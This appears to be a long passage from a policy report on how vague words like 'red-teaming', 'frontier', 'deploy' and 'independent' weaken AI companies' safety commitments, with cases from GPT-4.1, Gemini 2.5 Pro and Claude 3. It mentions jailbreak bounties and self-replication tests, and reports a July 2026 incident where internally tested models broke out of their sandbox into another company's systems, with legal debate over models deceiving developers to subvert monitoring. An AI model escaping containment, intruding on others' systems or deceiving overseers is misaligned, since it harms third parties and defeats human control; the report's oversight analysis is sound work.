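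A fixed question set would probably meet the executive order's definition, but it is a poor substitute for an adversarial search. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a model gives dangerous help for one in every thousand ways of phrasing a request. If an engineer asks 300 fixed questions, and each is an independent draw, the chance of seeing at least one failure is 1 − 0.999³⁰⁰, or about 26%, so the model would look safe roughly three times out of four. With 5,000 phrasings, the chance of finding a failure rises above 99%. A skilled attacker would need fewer attempts, because they could learn from each refusal what to try next.

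A company that promises to "assess" its model can do so on paper without testing it, much as British manufacturers could once use a desk study in place of a fire test on cladding. If the company had promised a test, a memo about published research would not be enough, because testing a model means following a procedure to determine something about it.

### What passed for red-teaming by 2024

In *Red-Teaming for Generative AI* (2024), Feffer, Sinha and colleagues examined what companies and researchers were calling red-teaming. They gathered public reports on six exercises: one each on Microsoft's Bing Chat, OpenAI's GPT-4 and DeepMind's Gopher, two on versions of Anthropic's Claude, and a public event at the hacker conference DEF CON. They also classified 104 research papers and read the comments submitted to NIST about red-teaming under the executive order.

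Some of the six exercises had a specific target, such as national security risks, while others looked for "harmful" behaviour in general. They also differed in which version of the model was attacked, who the attackers were, how much time and access they had, and what the company did with the results. Two of the reports described experts working for six or seven months before release. Crowdworkers and conference visitors spent about 30 to 50 minutes on a task, and under that time pressure they tended to stay with topics where harmful answers were easy to get. Some teams consisted of language models that attacked other language models.

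Some early work that its organisers called red-teaming was closer to open-ended experiment to find out what a model could do, which may have been useful but wasn't a search for flaws. The 104 papers also varied in method. In 20, people wrote and judged prompts by hand, and 42 added AI to that process. In 14, an algorithm kept altering a prompt until something went wrong, and 28 attacked a particular weak point, such as a model's poor grasp of less common languages.

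Feffer and colleagues concluded that using red-teaming as a catch-all answer to regulators' worries "verges on security theater", meaning a display of protection that may protect little. None of the six exercises led a company to withhold its model, and only half of the reports included examples of the harmful behaviour the attackers had found. But Feffer and colleagues were criticizing how people talked about red-teaming in public, and they recommend doing more of it alongside other checks. In every case, the attackers found harmful behaviour that more systematic methods seemed to have missed.

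The sample is small and drawn from news stories and published reports, so companies may have done better or worse work in private. Still, it shows that "red-teaming" was used for both seven months of expert attacks and a 40-minute session with a crowdworker. A company that promised red-teaming in July 2023 could have cited either to show it had kept its promise. The paper's remedy is a list of questions for organisers to answer before, during and after an exercise, including which version of the model they will attack, how they will judge success and who will see the report.

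### Conflicting uses in 2025 and 2026

Later work has not settled the word's meaning. Majumdar, Pendleton and Gupta (2025) argue in *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* that people use "red-teaming" too narrowly, which is nearly the opposite of the Center for Cybersecurity Policy's complaint. They trace the practice to a Prussian war game of 1812, in which red pieces stood for the enemy, and describe red-teaming as questioning a plan before anyone carries it out. They think a red team should be involved from the start of a project and ask whether AI is needed at all, and that a team that only looks for bad answers from a finished chatbot does a small part of the job. According to NIST's outline, some common uses of "red teaming" in AI conflict with each other and with those in other fields.

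The meaning of "audit" has shifted too. *Audit Cards* (Staufer, Reuel and colleagues, 2025) uses the word for any formalised evaluation of an AI model, whether a set of benchmark questions or a red-teaming exercise. In the ISO/IEC sense, by contrast, an auditor needs requirements to check against, and under the Illinois law the auditor mainly checks whether a company complies with its own framework. An "audited" model might therefore be one that outsiders red-teamed for a month or one whose developer was only checked for compliance with its own framework.

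Reports often don't describe the work fully enough for a reader to sort out such confusion. Staufer and colleagues scored how much 20 evaluation reports from 2023 to 2025 disclosed, on a scale from 0 (nothing) to 2 (comprehensive). The average was 1.15 for the procedures used but 0.35 for the evaluators' resources and access to the model. A reader can thus learn that a team red-teamed a model without learning whether the team had an hour or a month.

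Even a narrower technical term can have several meanings. "Uplift" usually refers to how much better people perform a task with an AI model's help, and researchers measure it by comparing volunteers who have access to the model with volunteers who don't. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) found that leading organisations use the word in conflicting ways. The research institute RAND counts any gain in human performance, while the UK's AI Safety Institute means the help a model might give to bad actors. Anthropic uses the word much as the AI Safety Institute does but doesn't define the method. OpenAI seldom uses it, and has used it for one model's improvement over another. So if a company reported "little uplift", it might mean that its new model is barely better than the last one, while readers might conclude that the model would be of little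 help to someone planning a poisoning.

NIST is still collecting definitions. In January 2026 it released a draft guide to automated benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks that a computer runs and scores. The announcement, *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, stated that consistent practices "are only beginning to emerge" and that such benchmarks cannot meet every evaluation objective. That August, more than three years after the first companies made their promises at the White House, NIST published *The TEVV-Athlon Framework for Evaluating AI Systems* (2026) and asked the public how to define and use "testing", "evaluation", "validation" and "verification".

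### Bug bounties that exclude jailbreaks

Two disputes over the White House commitments show how these gaps affect real promises. One is about bug bounties, which are standing offers to pay outsiders who report flaws in a company's products. In mid-2024, Transformer's *AI companies are falling short on their promises to the White House* reported that the programmes of Google, Microsoft and Meta excluded jailbreaks, which are prompts that get a model to ignore its safeguards. OpenAI's programme excluded issues with its models.

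Commitment 4 of the White House list lets companies either set up bounties, contests or prizes for reporting weaknesses "such as unsafe behaviors" or "include AI systems in their existing bug bounty programs". Only the first option mentions unsafe behaviour. An AI system includes the website, user accounts and other software around the model, so a company that pays for a report of a security hole in its chatbot's login page has arguably met the commitment through the second option.

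A company could also argue that bounties work well for flaws an engineer can reproduce and fix, whereas people keep finding new jailbreaks and no single patch will stop them all. The critic's best answer is that the commitment opens by stating that AI systems may still have weaknesses "even after robust red-teaming", so the bounties were presumably meant to catch what the red team had missed. That would include unsafe answers, which red teams look for at least as much as software flaws such as faulty login pages.

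This is a latitude case for Google, Microsoft and Meta. Zach Stein-Perlman, an independent researcher who tracked the companies' safety work, told Transformer that even a bounty excluding many model issues "arguably complies", and the second option supports this. OpenAI's case is a disputed reading. Its exclusion was broader, and Transformer treated it as a failure to do what the company had promised. OpenAI could reply that it had included the system and left out only the model, which is a strained but possible reading.

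The practical defence has since weakened, because Anthropic opened a bounty for jailbreaks in August 2024 and OpenAI offered prizes in 2025 for jailbreaks that got past its biology safeguards. But the wording has become looser in the Seoul text, where the companies affirm only that they will "incentivize third-party discovery and reporting of issues and vulnerabilities", with no mention of bounties or unsafe behaviour.

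### Meta and self-replication

The other dispute is about whether testing for one ability counts as testing for another. In Commitment 1, the companies promised that when designing their red-teaming they would give "significant attention" to several subjects, including models' capacity to copy themselves. Transformer reported that Microsoft and Meta did not appear to test for this. A Meta spokesperson replied that the company did not specifically test for self-replication but did assess its models for autonomous cyber capabilities, which could be considered a precursor.

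The reply makes sense if a model could copy itself only by breaking into computers, since a model that tests showed could not break in would then need no separate test for copying. For Meta, that condition is doubtful. At the time, Meta let anyone download the weights of its Llama models, so a Llama model would not have had to steal its own weights. It would have had to find a computer, install the files and keep itself running. A test of hacking skill might cover some of those steps, but a model that was bad at hacking could still be able to rent a server.

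A high score on the cyber test would not show that a model can self-replicate either, since a model that is good at hacking might still fail to set up a working copy of itself. The precursor test gives some evidence about self-replication, but probably less for Meta than for a company that keeps its weights secret.

But the promise was to give the subject "significant attention", and Commitment 1 doesn't require that attention to include a dedicated test. The reported answer doesn't show whether Meta kept this promise. If Meta's staff studied self-replication, decided that cyber ability was the main obstacle and chose their tests accordingly, that would be attention, even if their reasoning was wrong. If they chose the cyber tests for other reasons and mentioned self-replication only when a journalist asked, it would be hard to call that significant attention.

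Meta's case is therefore a dispute over how to read the commitment, and the critic has the stronger argument unless Meta can show that it considered self-replication when it designed the tests. Meta's reported answer also left out a possible defence. The commitment covered only models more powerful overall than any already released, and Meta's Llama models of that period arguably were not. Microsoft's case is unverifiable, because Transformer reported no reply from the company, only that it did not appear to run such tests.

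The same argument would be hard to make under the Seoul commitments. The companies promise red-teaming for "severe and novel threats" but do not name self-replication, so a critic would first have to show that self-replication is such a threat.

### Broad words and immature methods

Leaving these words undefined is defensible because methods for checking AI models change quickly. A promise that named a particular benchmark in 2023 might by now require companies to run a test that every new model passes. NIST gives this pace of change as its reason for proposing a general framework instead of specific technical rules. It also warns that some characteristics can't be turned into testable criteria. If a law required a test for one of those, companies would probably produce a number that meant very little.

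This is a good argument for leaving the choice of technique open, but a much weaker one for leaving open what kind of activity a company has promised. Even without a mature science of evaluation, people can tell a memo from an experiment, or a fixed set of questions from an attacker who adapts to the model's answers. ISO/IEC's definition of testing covers every sort of product and names no technique. The White House drafters could have required companies to try to elicit each listed behaviour from the model itself, and let them choose the method. A company that knew of no way to do this for self-replication could have said so publicly. Under that requirement, Meta's cyber tests alone would not have been enough, and the sentence would not have gone out of date.

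The EU's Code of Practice has since distinguished model evaluations from the wider process of risk assessment. The voluntary texts make no such distinctions. They also set no date for revisiting their terms, so a company can cite the immaturity of testing methods for as long as those methods keep changing.

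## Which model must be tested, and before what event

A company that has promised months of expert red-teaming still has to choose which model to test and when to finish. If it may test an early version, skip any model weaker than a rival's, or treat the first weeks of public use as an experiment, the public can be using a model that nobody has tested. Most documents settle these points in a few words. "Frontier" determines which models must be tested, and "deploy" or "release" determines the event before which testing must be finished.

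### Two versions of "frontier" at the White House

The White House's July 2023 list covers only models "overall more powerful than the current industry frontier", while its September list compares each new model with the signatory's own best. To illustrate the difference, suppose overall power could be scored on a single scale and the best model on the market scores 80.

| Invented release | July text | September text |
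|---|---|---|
| A trailing company improves its own best from 50 to 65 | Out of scope | In scope |
| The market leader goes from 80 to 90 | In scope | In scope |
| The market leader adds a cheaper model that scores 70 | Out of scope | Out of scope |
| A company releases a model that scores 85 and keeps one that scores 90 for its own staff | In scope | Arguably out of scope |

The September wording made sense for latecomers, because under the July wording a company that never caught up with the leaders would never have had to red-team anything. But the September wording refers to models a company has "produced", while the July examples are "currently released" models. A company could therefore keep its best model in-house, sell its second best, and argue that the September promise doesn't apply, even if the model it sells is better than everything else on the market.

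Both lists narrow the duty further by limiting red-teaming to "major public releases of new models" and reports to "significant" ones, and neither defines "major", "significant" or "new". No one has a single scale of overall power either. A model could be worse than its rivals at most tasks but the best in the world at designing proteins, and the duty would not cover it because it is not more powerful "overall".

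In AGORA's copy of the text, the Seoul signatories define frontier AI as highly capable general-purpose models that "match or exceed the capabilities present in the most advanced models". A model that only equalled GPT-4 in 2023 would have met this definition but not the July one. The threshold still rises whenever a competitor releases a more capable model.

California's SB 53 sets a fixed threshold instead. In the text in AGORA, a frontier model is a general-purpose model trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, including any later fine-tuning (extra training that adapts a finished model). A developer can work out in advance whether it will cross that threshold, whatever its rivals do. But outsiders can't easily check the figure, and the threshold will miss a model that becomes dangerous with less computing power. The law requires the state's Department of Technology to recommend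 updates to the definition every year, starting by 1 January 2027, and to consider whether outsiders could verify that a model meets it.

### GPT-4.1

OpenAI released the GPT-4.1 family on 14 April 2025 without a system card. The company told reporters that GPT-4.1 "is not a frontier model" and so would not get one, according to TechCrunch's *OpenAI ships GPT-4.1 without a safety report* (2025). Kahn and Nolan (2025) reported in *Google released safety risks report of Gemini 2.5 Pro* that OpenAI did not consider it a frontier model because the company's reasoning models, such as o3 and o4-mini, scored better on many benchmarks.

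The choice of those two models is slightly odd, because OpenAI released them two days after GPT-4.1. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro was already available when GPT-4.1 launched, and Google was advertising it as the leader on common benchmarks. GPT-4.1 was probably behind the frontier on any ordinary reading of the word.

CyberScoop's *Outside experts pick up the slack on safety testing* reports that OpenAI, when asked about its policy, pointed to a 2023 blog post that uses the same "current industry frontier" wording as the July list. OpenAI also cited its own safety framework, which focuses on new or updated deployments that could plausibly reach a danger threshold not covered in an earlier report. GPT-4.1 is a latitude case under the White House list, because "overall more powerful" lets a company leave out a model that is merely very good. It is probably also one under the Seoul definition, although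 a critic could say that it matched the best models at programming.

This exemption for weaker models makes sense for tests of ability. If a company has tested its strongest model and found that it can't help anyone build a weapon, a weaker model presumably can't either. The same reasoning works much less well for safeguards, because a weaker model's safeguards may be easier to bypass.

SplxAI, a firm that sells AI red-teaming, had GPT-4.1 and the older GPT-4o play a financial adviser in more than 1,000 simulated conversations. CyberScoop reported that GPT-4.1 was three times as likely to wander off topic and allow deliberate misuse. These failures are far less serious than helping someone build a bioweapon, and better instructions improved the results. Still, the test suggests that an update can make a model more capable but less reliable.

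OpenAI had also presented GPT-4.1 as more capable than GPT-4o. GPT-4o's safety evaluation had found some risks, all below the level at which OpenAI would have withheld the model. As Kahn and Nolan pointed out, outsiders cannot verify whether GPT-4.1's risks exceeded that level, because OpenAI published no report on it.

### Updates and early versions

A company that changes a model every few weeks has to decide when a changed version counts as a new model. In April 2025 a Google spokesperson said the company would publish a full safety report "once per model family". Kevin Bankston of the Center for Democracy and Technology, a Washington think tank, worried that Google might stop publishing separate results for versions fine-tuned for coding or cybersecurity, which can behave very differently from the original.

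Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, said that the company had dropped a commitment to test fine-tuned models. Adler thought dropping a commitment was better than keeping it and ignoring it, and accepted that people could disagree about whether such tests were needed, but wanted OpenAI to be clearer about the change. The complaint is more about candour than about a broken commitment, since a company can rewrite its own framework.

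SB 53 requires a developer to publish a report before or when it deploys a new frontier model or a "substantially modified version" of an existing one. The developer's own framework describes how it decides whether a modification is substantial, so small updates could add up to a large change without triggering a new report. Suppose a company treats a 10% gain in ability over the previous version as substantial, and ships five updates that are each 8% better than the last. The fifth is about 47% better than the model in the report (1.08⁵ ≈ 1.47), but no single update reached 10%. If the company had to compare each update with the last version it had assessed, the second update would require a new report.

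OpenAI provides a milder, real example of what Birch, the invented company, did by testing its model halfway through training. In December 2024 OpenAI drew criticism for a safety report with benchmark results from a different version of the model than the one it deployed, according to TechCrunch, which reported no reply from the company on this point. Whether this counts as testing the deployed model is disputed. OpenAI could call both versions one model, and a critic could answer that customers only ever used the deployed version. The answer depends on how much changed between the versions, which the benchmark scores alone can't settle.

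A rule that counts only tests of the final version would be hard to comply with, because whenever testers find a flaw and engineers fix it, the fix produces a new version that nobody has tested. A more workable rule might require the company to repeat any test whose results a change could plausibly affect. Three more months of training, as at Birch, could affect the results of every test.

### The release of Gemini 2.5 Pro

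Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro on 25 March 2025, called it "experimental", and published no safety report. Within days it opened the model to hundreds of millions of free users, explaining on X that "we want to get our most intelligent model into more people's hands asap", TIME later reported.

On 2 April a Google DeepMind spokesperson said that the company had tested the model before release and that a report was "forthcoming". The statement did not answer questions about whether the British or American government institutes had tested the model (Nolan and Kahn, 2025, *Google's latest AI model is missing a key safety report*). The next day Tulsee Doshi, who led the Gemini product, said the report was missing because the release was experimental. She said Google would let people try the model in a limited way, improve it using their feedback, and publish a model card (its name for a system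 card) at the production launch.

The first model card came out on 16 April, 22 days after the release, together with a "preview" version of the model. PauseAI's *Google's violation of the Frontier AI Safety Commitments*, a timeline by a campaign group, describes the preview as essentially the same model. The card had only a brief section on safety and did not mention outside testers. Bankston called it "meager" and suspected that Google had not finished its testing. Google said any suggestion that it had broken its commitments was "inaccurate" and promised a more detailed report with the final version.

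A 17-page update followed on 28 April, 34 days after the release. It reported "significant" but not yet dangerous improvements in areas including hacking, and mentioned outside testers without naming them. Google published a longer report in late June that did not name them either.

On 29 August, sixty British lawmakers accused Google DeepMind of breaking the promises it made in Seoul. In PauseAI UK's *Letter to Sir Demis Hassabis* (2025), they wrote that once anyone on the internet can use a model, "it has been deployed in every meaningful sense", whatever its label. They asked Google to adopt that definition of deployment, set a timeline for future safety reports, and say who tested each model and when.

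Google replied that it was keeping its public commitments. *British lawmakers accuse Google DeepMind of 'breach of trust'* (Nolan, 2025) quotes its statement, which described "rigorous safety checks, including by U.K. AISI and other third-party testers" as part of its development process and said Gemini 2.5 was "no exception". AISI is the AI Security Institute, the British government's testing body. Google also told TIME that it had shared the model with the institute and with outside experts, including the firms Apollo Research, Dreadnode and Vaultis. But the institute got access only after the model's release on 25 March, while anyone who read the statement on its own would probably have assumed it had access before then.

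### Verdicts on Gemini 2.5 Pro

Commitment I was a promise to assess risks and to consider outside evaluations "as appropriate", but the lawmakers' letter describes it as a promise of "conducting safety tests" before deployment. Google says it ran tests before 25 March, and nobody has shown that it didn't. The clause also leaves room for giving the institute the model late, even though governments and companies had agreed at Bletchley to collaborate on testing new models. PauseAI seems to have noticed this, since its timeline accuses Google of violating only the "spirit" of Commitment I.

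The commitments also gave Google latitude over when to publish the report. Commitment VII promises public transparency and the White House list promises reports on significant public releases, but neither sets a date. Even if critics are right that Google deployed the model in March, they can't point to a deadline it missed. The word "experimental" therefore helped Google less than the argument about it suggested. It would have mattered a great deal if Google had run no tests before the release, because its only defence under Commitment I would then have been that an experimental release is not a deployment. The label makes no difference under the White House list, where the event is a "public release", because a model open to hundreds of millions of people is publicly released.

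Google's position is weakest on Commitment VIII, the promise to explain how, "if at all", outsiders such as governments take part in assessing risks. PauseAI calls Google's silence an explicit violation. That reading is disputed, but the critics have the stronger case, because journalists asked Google directly in April and a promise to explain means little if the company can wait almost five months to answer. Google could reply that the clause has no deadline, that it doesn't clearly require a separate explanation for each model, and that the company did explain in August.

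OpenAI launched Deep Research, a research tool, in February 2025 and published its safety report 22 days later, the same gap as Google's. The company told TIME it had done "rigorous safety testing". The timing is a latitude case for the same reason as Google's, but without any argument about an experimental label.

A definition would have changed the result here. In the text that AGORA reproduces, SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, defines "deploy" as letting a third party use, modify or copy a frontier model, or combine it with other software. The definition excludes access given "for the primary purpose of developing or evaluating" the model, so a company can give a model to a red team without triggering the duty to publish.

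Google said it released the experimental model to get it into people's hands, and few of those hundreds of millions of people were using it in order to evaluate it. That weakens the argument Google might make that the exclusion applies because users were supplying feedback. If the law had applied in March 2025 and the model had crossed the computing threshold, publishing the assessment summaries 22 days late would have been a clear breach.

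California's definition is also wider than the lawmakers'. It covers a model sold only to a few banks, because the banks are third parties, even though the model is not publicly accessible. Doshi's case for trial releases still has some force, because a small trial can expose faults that laboratory tests miss, but Google's trial was too large. A drafter could allow trials but cap the number of users or weeks.

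### Models that stay inside the company

Under SB 53, a developer that trains a powerful model and uses it only internally, for example to write its code, has not deployed it, because the company's own staff are not a third party. The developer therefore does not have to publish a report on the model.

The law does cover such models in other ways. A large developer must follow its own framework, which has to describe how the developer manages catastrophic risk from internal use, including the risk that a model gets around its oversight. The framework must also describe how the developer reviews its risk assessments before deciding to deploy a model or "use it extensively internally". Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule it chooses, the developer sends the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of "any assessment" of catastrophic risk from internal use. These summaries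 are exempt from California's public records law.

"Extensively" is not defined, so a company could let fifty engineers use a model every day and maintain that this was not yet extensive use. The words "any assessment" require the company to pass on what it has, but on their own do not oblige it to make an assessment by a particular date. Under the written schedule, the state could also learn of a risk months after staff started using the model. The public cannot verify whether developers exploit any of this, because it does not see the summaries.

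### The July 2026 incident and California's law

In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that models it was testing internally had broken into the systems of another company, Hugging Face. A duty to test before deployment would not have prevented the break-in, because it happened during a test. The legal question was whether OpenAI had to report it to California.

SB 53 gives developers 15 days to report a "critical safety incident", and defines four kinds. Two require a death or bodily injury, one from tampering with or theft of a model's weights and the other from loss of control of a model. Another is harm from a catastrophic risk, which the law defines as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in damage. Nobody reported such harm. The last kind, which requires no injury, is a model deceiving its developer to subvert controls or monitoring, in a way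 that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk, "outside of the context of an evaluation designed to elicit this behavior".

KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* says the law expressly excludes the kind of safety evaluation OpenAI was running, but the exclusion applies only to the deception clause. In that clause, "this behavior" most naturally means deception, and OpenAI was measuring skill at hacking. A lawyer could argue that the models deceived OpenAI during a test of something else. The lawyer would then have to show that the deception demonstrated a materially higher risk of catastrophe, and the law gives no method for measuring that risk.

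Jonathan Snow, a deputy director at the state's Office of Emergency Services, sided with OpenAI, telling a hearing on 10 August that the incident "did not meet the threshold", according to Mission Local, a San Francisco news site. In December, the office of Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chaired the committee, still called it "unclear" whether the attack qualified. The state's Attorney General has announced an investigation.

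The incident plainly falls outside the clauses about injury and catastrophic harm, and whether the deception clause covers it is disputed. OpenAI did not respond to KQED, but a spokesperson told Bloomberg that the company had been in touch with law enforcement and other authorities. OpenAI had also made the incident public itself. The gap came partly from undefined words, but mostly from numbers and conditions that the drafters had spelled out, which described much worse events than this one.

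State Senator Scott Wiener, who wrote SB 53, believes that his earlier bill, SB 1047, would have covered the incident. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047 in 2024. Wiener told KQED that he still considers SB 53 a strong law.

### Proposals to cover models before release

On 21 August 2026 OpenAI asked California to extend SB 53 to frontier models still in training or evaluation. Developers would have to monitor these models for serious incidents, which OpenAI defined as conduct that could get past a third party's security controls and compromise its confidential information. *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought*, in The Next Web, reports that OpenAI did not support SB 53 until after Newsom signed it. The proposed definition closely fits the July incident but may be too narrow, because a model that escaped and damaged a system without exposing anything confidential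 might fall outside it.

*OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) reports an objection from Darren Kimura, who runs an AI control company, that such monitoring would cost smaller developers more than they could easily afford and so protect OpenAI from competition. Kimura also said the rules may be needed anyway. The strength of his objection depends on another scope word, "large." If the duty applied only to "large" developers, as SB 53's framework duty does, most small companies would avoid the expense.

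OpenAI made its request near the end of California's legislative session. At an oversight hearing on 27 October, Bauer-Kahan promised a "comprehensive" package of bills for the next session, according to *California lawmakers call for 'comprehensive' slate of AI safeguards and regulations* (Leathley, 2026). Two weeks later, in *Trust but Verify*, Singer, Bateman and colleagues (2026) called SB 53 a critical first step and urged the state to make sure that the government hears enough about serious incidents. They also warned of AI that fully automates AI research, a danger that could arise before a company releases anything.

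Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan introduced the ASSURE Act (AB 1) on 7 December. According to her office's *ASSURE Act AI Safety Standards, Uniform Review, and Enforcement Act* (2026), the bill would require developers to assess frontier models for catastrophic risk before internal use as well as before release. It would also extend incident reporting to include the loss-of-control cases of that summer and shorten the reporting deadline from 15 days to 24 hours. It would define a "large" developer as one that spends over $100 million a year on frontier research and development. SB 53 uses revenue instead, so a well-funded laboratory with nothing to sell can fall below its threshold.

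The bill would close the gap for a company whose staff use a model before it has been assessed. But "internal use" will need as careful a definition as "deploy" did. Engineers have to run a model to test it, so the law must distinguish testing from use, and a company could describe months of ordinary work as testing. The assessment duty also might not have covered the July incident, which happened while OpenAI was still testing what its models could do. The wider reporting duty matters more in such cases because it applies whether or not anyone has begun to use the model.

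## Who must do the testing

A document can specify which model a company must test, and by when, and still let the company do all the testing itself. Many documents therefore call for a tester who is "external", "third-party" or "independent", or for testing "with governments". These terms narrow down who the tester can be, but mostly don't specify who pays, who chooses the tests, how much access the tester gets to the model and for how long, or who may publish the results.

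### Four descriptions of an outsider

"External" testing excludes only testing by the company's own staff. Suppose Birch, the invented company that tested its model for a day, hires a consultant for two afternoons. Birch pays the consultant, supplies the questions, provides the same chatbot that customers use and asks the consultant to sign a confidentiality agreement. This counts as external testing, even though the public may learn only that it took place.

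"Third-party" comes from product testing, where the maker is the first party, the buyer is the second, and a third party is neither. Makers routinely pay third-party laboratories, so Birch's consultant probably still qualifies. It is less clear that testers who want to use the product themselves do. A government that plans to use a model to defend its own networks is partly a customer, and may welcome evidence that the model is good at hacking.

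"Independent" is a stricter requirement, but the drafter has to say whom the tester must be independent of, and in what respect. A testing firm may own no shares in a developer but still depend on it for next year's contract, or choose every test itself but still need the developer's permission to publish. Even a tester who takes no money needs access, and a developer can decline to invite back one who was harshly critical.

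When companies test "with governments", taxpayers usually pay and officials can design their own tests. But unless a law gives officials a right of access, the company decides what they see and when. Governments also have their own reasons to keep results secret, for instance when a test reveals a way to break into widely used software.

### The Bletchley texts

The best-known promise of government testing dates from 2 November 2023, the last day of the Bletchley summit. In *Prime Minister's speech at the AI Safety Summit*, Sunak (2023) said that until then only the companies had tested the safety of new models. He announced that governments and companies had "reached a landmark agreement" to work together on testing models before release.

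The session statement, which the UK government published the same day, uses much more cautious wording. It lists ten countries, the European Union and ten companies or divisions as participants. They "recognised the importance" of collaborating on testing, "noted" that it was hard, and "expressed the shared ambition" to put the session's outcomes into practice. Governments "plan" to invest in testing. Developers have a responsibility "to devise and conduct safety testing", which describes testing by the developers themselves.

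External evaluation appears mainly as a job for governments, which "recognise their increasing role" in ensuring it happens for models developed within their own countries. The tests "should be conducted before and after" deployment, with no mention of who must conduct them. The text contains no commitment by any company to give anyone a model.

As chair, Britain also summarized the whole summit. In the UK government's *Chair's Summary of the AI Safety Summit 2023, Bletchley Park* (2023), countries and companies "agreed to state-led testing" of the next generation of models before release. In a later passage, the companies agreed to support "appropriate independent evaluation and testing" of their next models. Britain also "welcomed commitments from companies in attendance" to work with its new AI Safety Institute to allow testing before deployment. A week later, ministers repeated much of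 this in a written statement, UK Parliament's *Update on the AI Safety Summit* (2023), which opened with a shorter version, "a joint agreement for frontier AI models to be tested for safety".

| Text | What the companies did | Who would test | When |
|---|---|---|---|
| UK government, session statement | "Recognised", "noted" and "acknowledged" | Developers, with governments seeing to external evaluations | "Before and after" deployment, as something that "should" happen |
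| Sunak's speech | "Reached a landmark agreement" | Governments and companies together | Before release |
| UK government, chair's summary | "Agreed" to support testing and made "commitments" to the institute | States, including through their institutes | Before release |
| UK Parliament, written statement | Joined a "joint agreement" | Not stated in the short version | Before and after release |

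The words that could bind a company, "agreed" and "commitments", come from the British government's accounts of the meeting. The chair's summary is meant "to reflect the discussions held", and no company signed it. Even at face value, "support" and "appropriate" leave a lot to a company's discretion. The commitments on testing before deployment sound more specific, but the summary doesn't reproduce them or name the companies that made them.

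Earlier in 2023, Sunak told London Tech Week that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind would give British researchers early access to new models, according to Morrison's *Rishi Sunak touts UK AI safety research at London Tech Week*. "Early" might mean before release, or only before other researchers got access. At Bletchley, Sunak welcomed the companies' agreement "to deepen the privileged access" that Britain already had.

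The companies themselves promised less that day. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Dario Amodei of Anthropic both praised the new institute in the UK government's *World leaders, top AI companies set out plan for safety testing* (2023). Amodei looked forward to "partnering closely", but neither mentioned handing over a model before release. UKTN's *Companies agree to test safety of AI models before release, says Sunak* (2023) said it was unclear whether the agreement was voluntary or binding. The Otago Daily Times' *AI developers and govts agree on testing* described an agreement on "the principle" of rigorous assessment before and after deployment.

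### Claude 3 and the missing promise

In April 2024 Politico reported that the arrangement was failing. According to a newsletter from the Center for AI Safety, an American non-profit, Politico found that only Google DeepMind had shared its models with the British institute before deployment, while OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta had not. Anthropic had released Claude 3, which the newsletter called the most powerful language model then available to the public, without first giving the institute access to it.

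Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark called pre-deployment testing "a nice idea but very difficult to implement". A Meta spokesperson argued that an American company should only have to comply with American regulations. The newsletter took all this as a strong signal that AI companies should not be trusted to keep safety commitments that conflict with their business interests.

Some readers of the Center for AI Safety newsletter doubted that there had been a commitment to break. In the comments, one suspected that the informal agreement was only the session statement, which was "devoid of specific commitments". Another thought the companies had probably made a verbal or handshake agreement and violated its spirit, but that it would be incorrect to say they had broken specific written commitments. This reader's best evidence for an agreement was that the companies had not disputed it when journalists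 asked. The newsletter's authors revised its opening paragraph in response to this criticism.

The companies' silence is weak evidence that they had promised anything. A company that hopes to work with a government has good reason not to contradict its prime minister in public, and Clark's remark makes sense whether or not Anthropic had made a promise. The companies can still be faulted for their silence, because they knew what Sunak had told the public and could have corrected him.

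Accounts of who had promised access also conflict. *Safety first?* (2024), from the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research institute, states that Google, OpenAI, Microsoft and Anthropic committed before the summit to give pre-release access. Meta is not on that list, although Politico named it among the companies that had not shared a model. The government's own institute, UK AISI, gave a more positive account in 2024. It wrote that it had tested one frontier model before deployment and that "the testing agreement at Bletchley" had led to "real engagement from the leading companies", which could mean access or only meetings about access.

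None of these companies breached the session statement, because it did not require them to share a model. Meta's argument also fits the statement's wording, which makes each government responsible for models developed in its own country. Google DeepMind, the only company that gave access, has its headquarters in London.

Meta's argument is weaker under the chair's summary, where companies had supposedly agreed to work with the British institute. If Anthropic promised the institute a chance to test each new model before release, releasing Claude 3 without that chance was a clear breach. If it promised only to work towards such tests, the wording left it latitude to release the model without a test. Outsiders have never seen the commitments, so they can't verify the accusation. Some private assurance seems likely, because ministers reported commitments to Parliament in writing.

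Defining "independent" or "testing" would not have helped here, because the promise itself was missing. The British government described the agreement in stronger terms than the session statement did, and the public then judged the companies by the government's description. The companies could have settled most of the argument by each publishing what access they would give and when.

### Outside evaluators in the Seoul text

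The Seoul commitments of May 2024, made a month after Politico's report, did put outside evaluation in writing. Under Commitment I in AGORA's copy, companies should consider evaluation results "as appropriate", including those from "independent third-party evaluators, their home governments", and other bodies those governments "deem appropriate".

A company can avoid independent testing without relying on the words "as appropriate." The clause doesn't require it to commission an outside test or lend anyone a model. The words "such as" make the listed evaluators examples, so a report from Birch's consultant could serve as well as one from a government. The words "if at all" in Commitment VIII allow for a company that never lets outsiders in, though a critic could object that such a company defeats the purpose of the clause.

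The phrase "home governments" also gives Meta much of what it had argued for. An American company's home government is the US government, so the British institute qualifies only as a body the US government deems appropriate, or as an example the commitment doesn't list. OpenAI or Meta could ignore the British institute and still meet Commitment I. Google's position is harder to classify, because DeepMind is based in London and its parent company is in California.

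### Levels of access

Testers with the least access can only send the model prompts and read its answers, usually through an API, a connection that lets software send requests to the model. Deeper access might include a copy of the model without its safeguards, permission to retrain it, or its weights. Some testers also want to see the training data, read internal documents and question the engineers.

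The Ada Lovelace Institute found in 2024 that government institutes, when they got access to a model at all, could usually prompt it through an API but could not examine its training data. Ada Lovelace's researchers had spoken to dozens of people who worked on evaluations or on safety in other industries.

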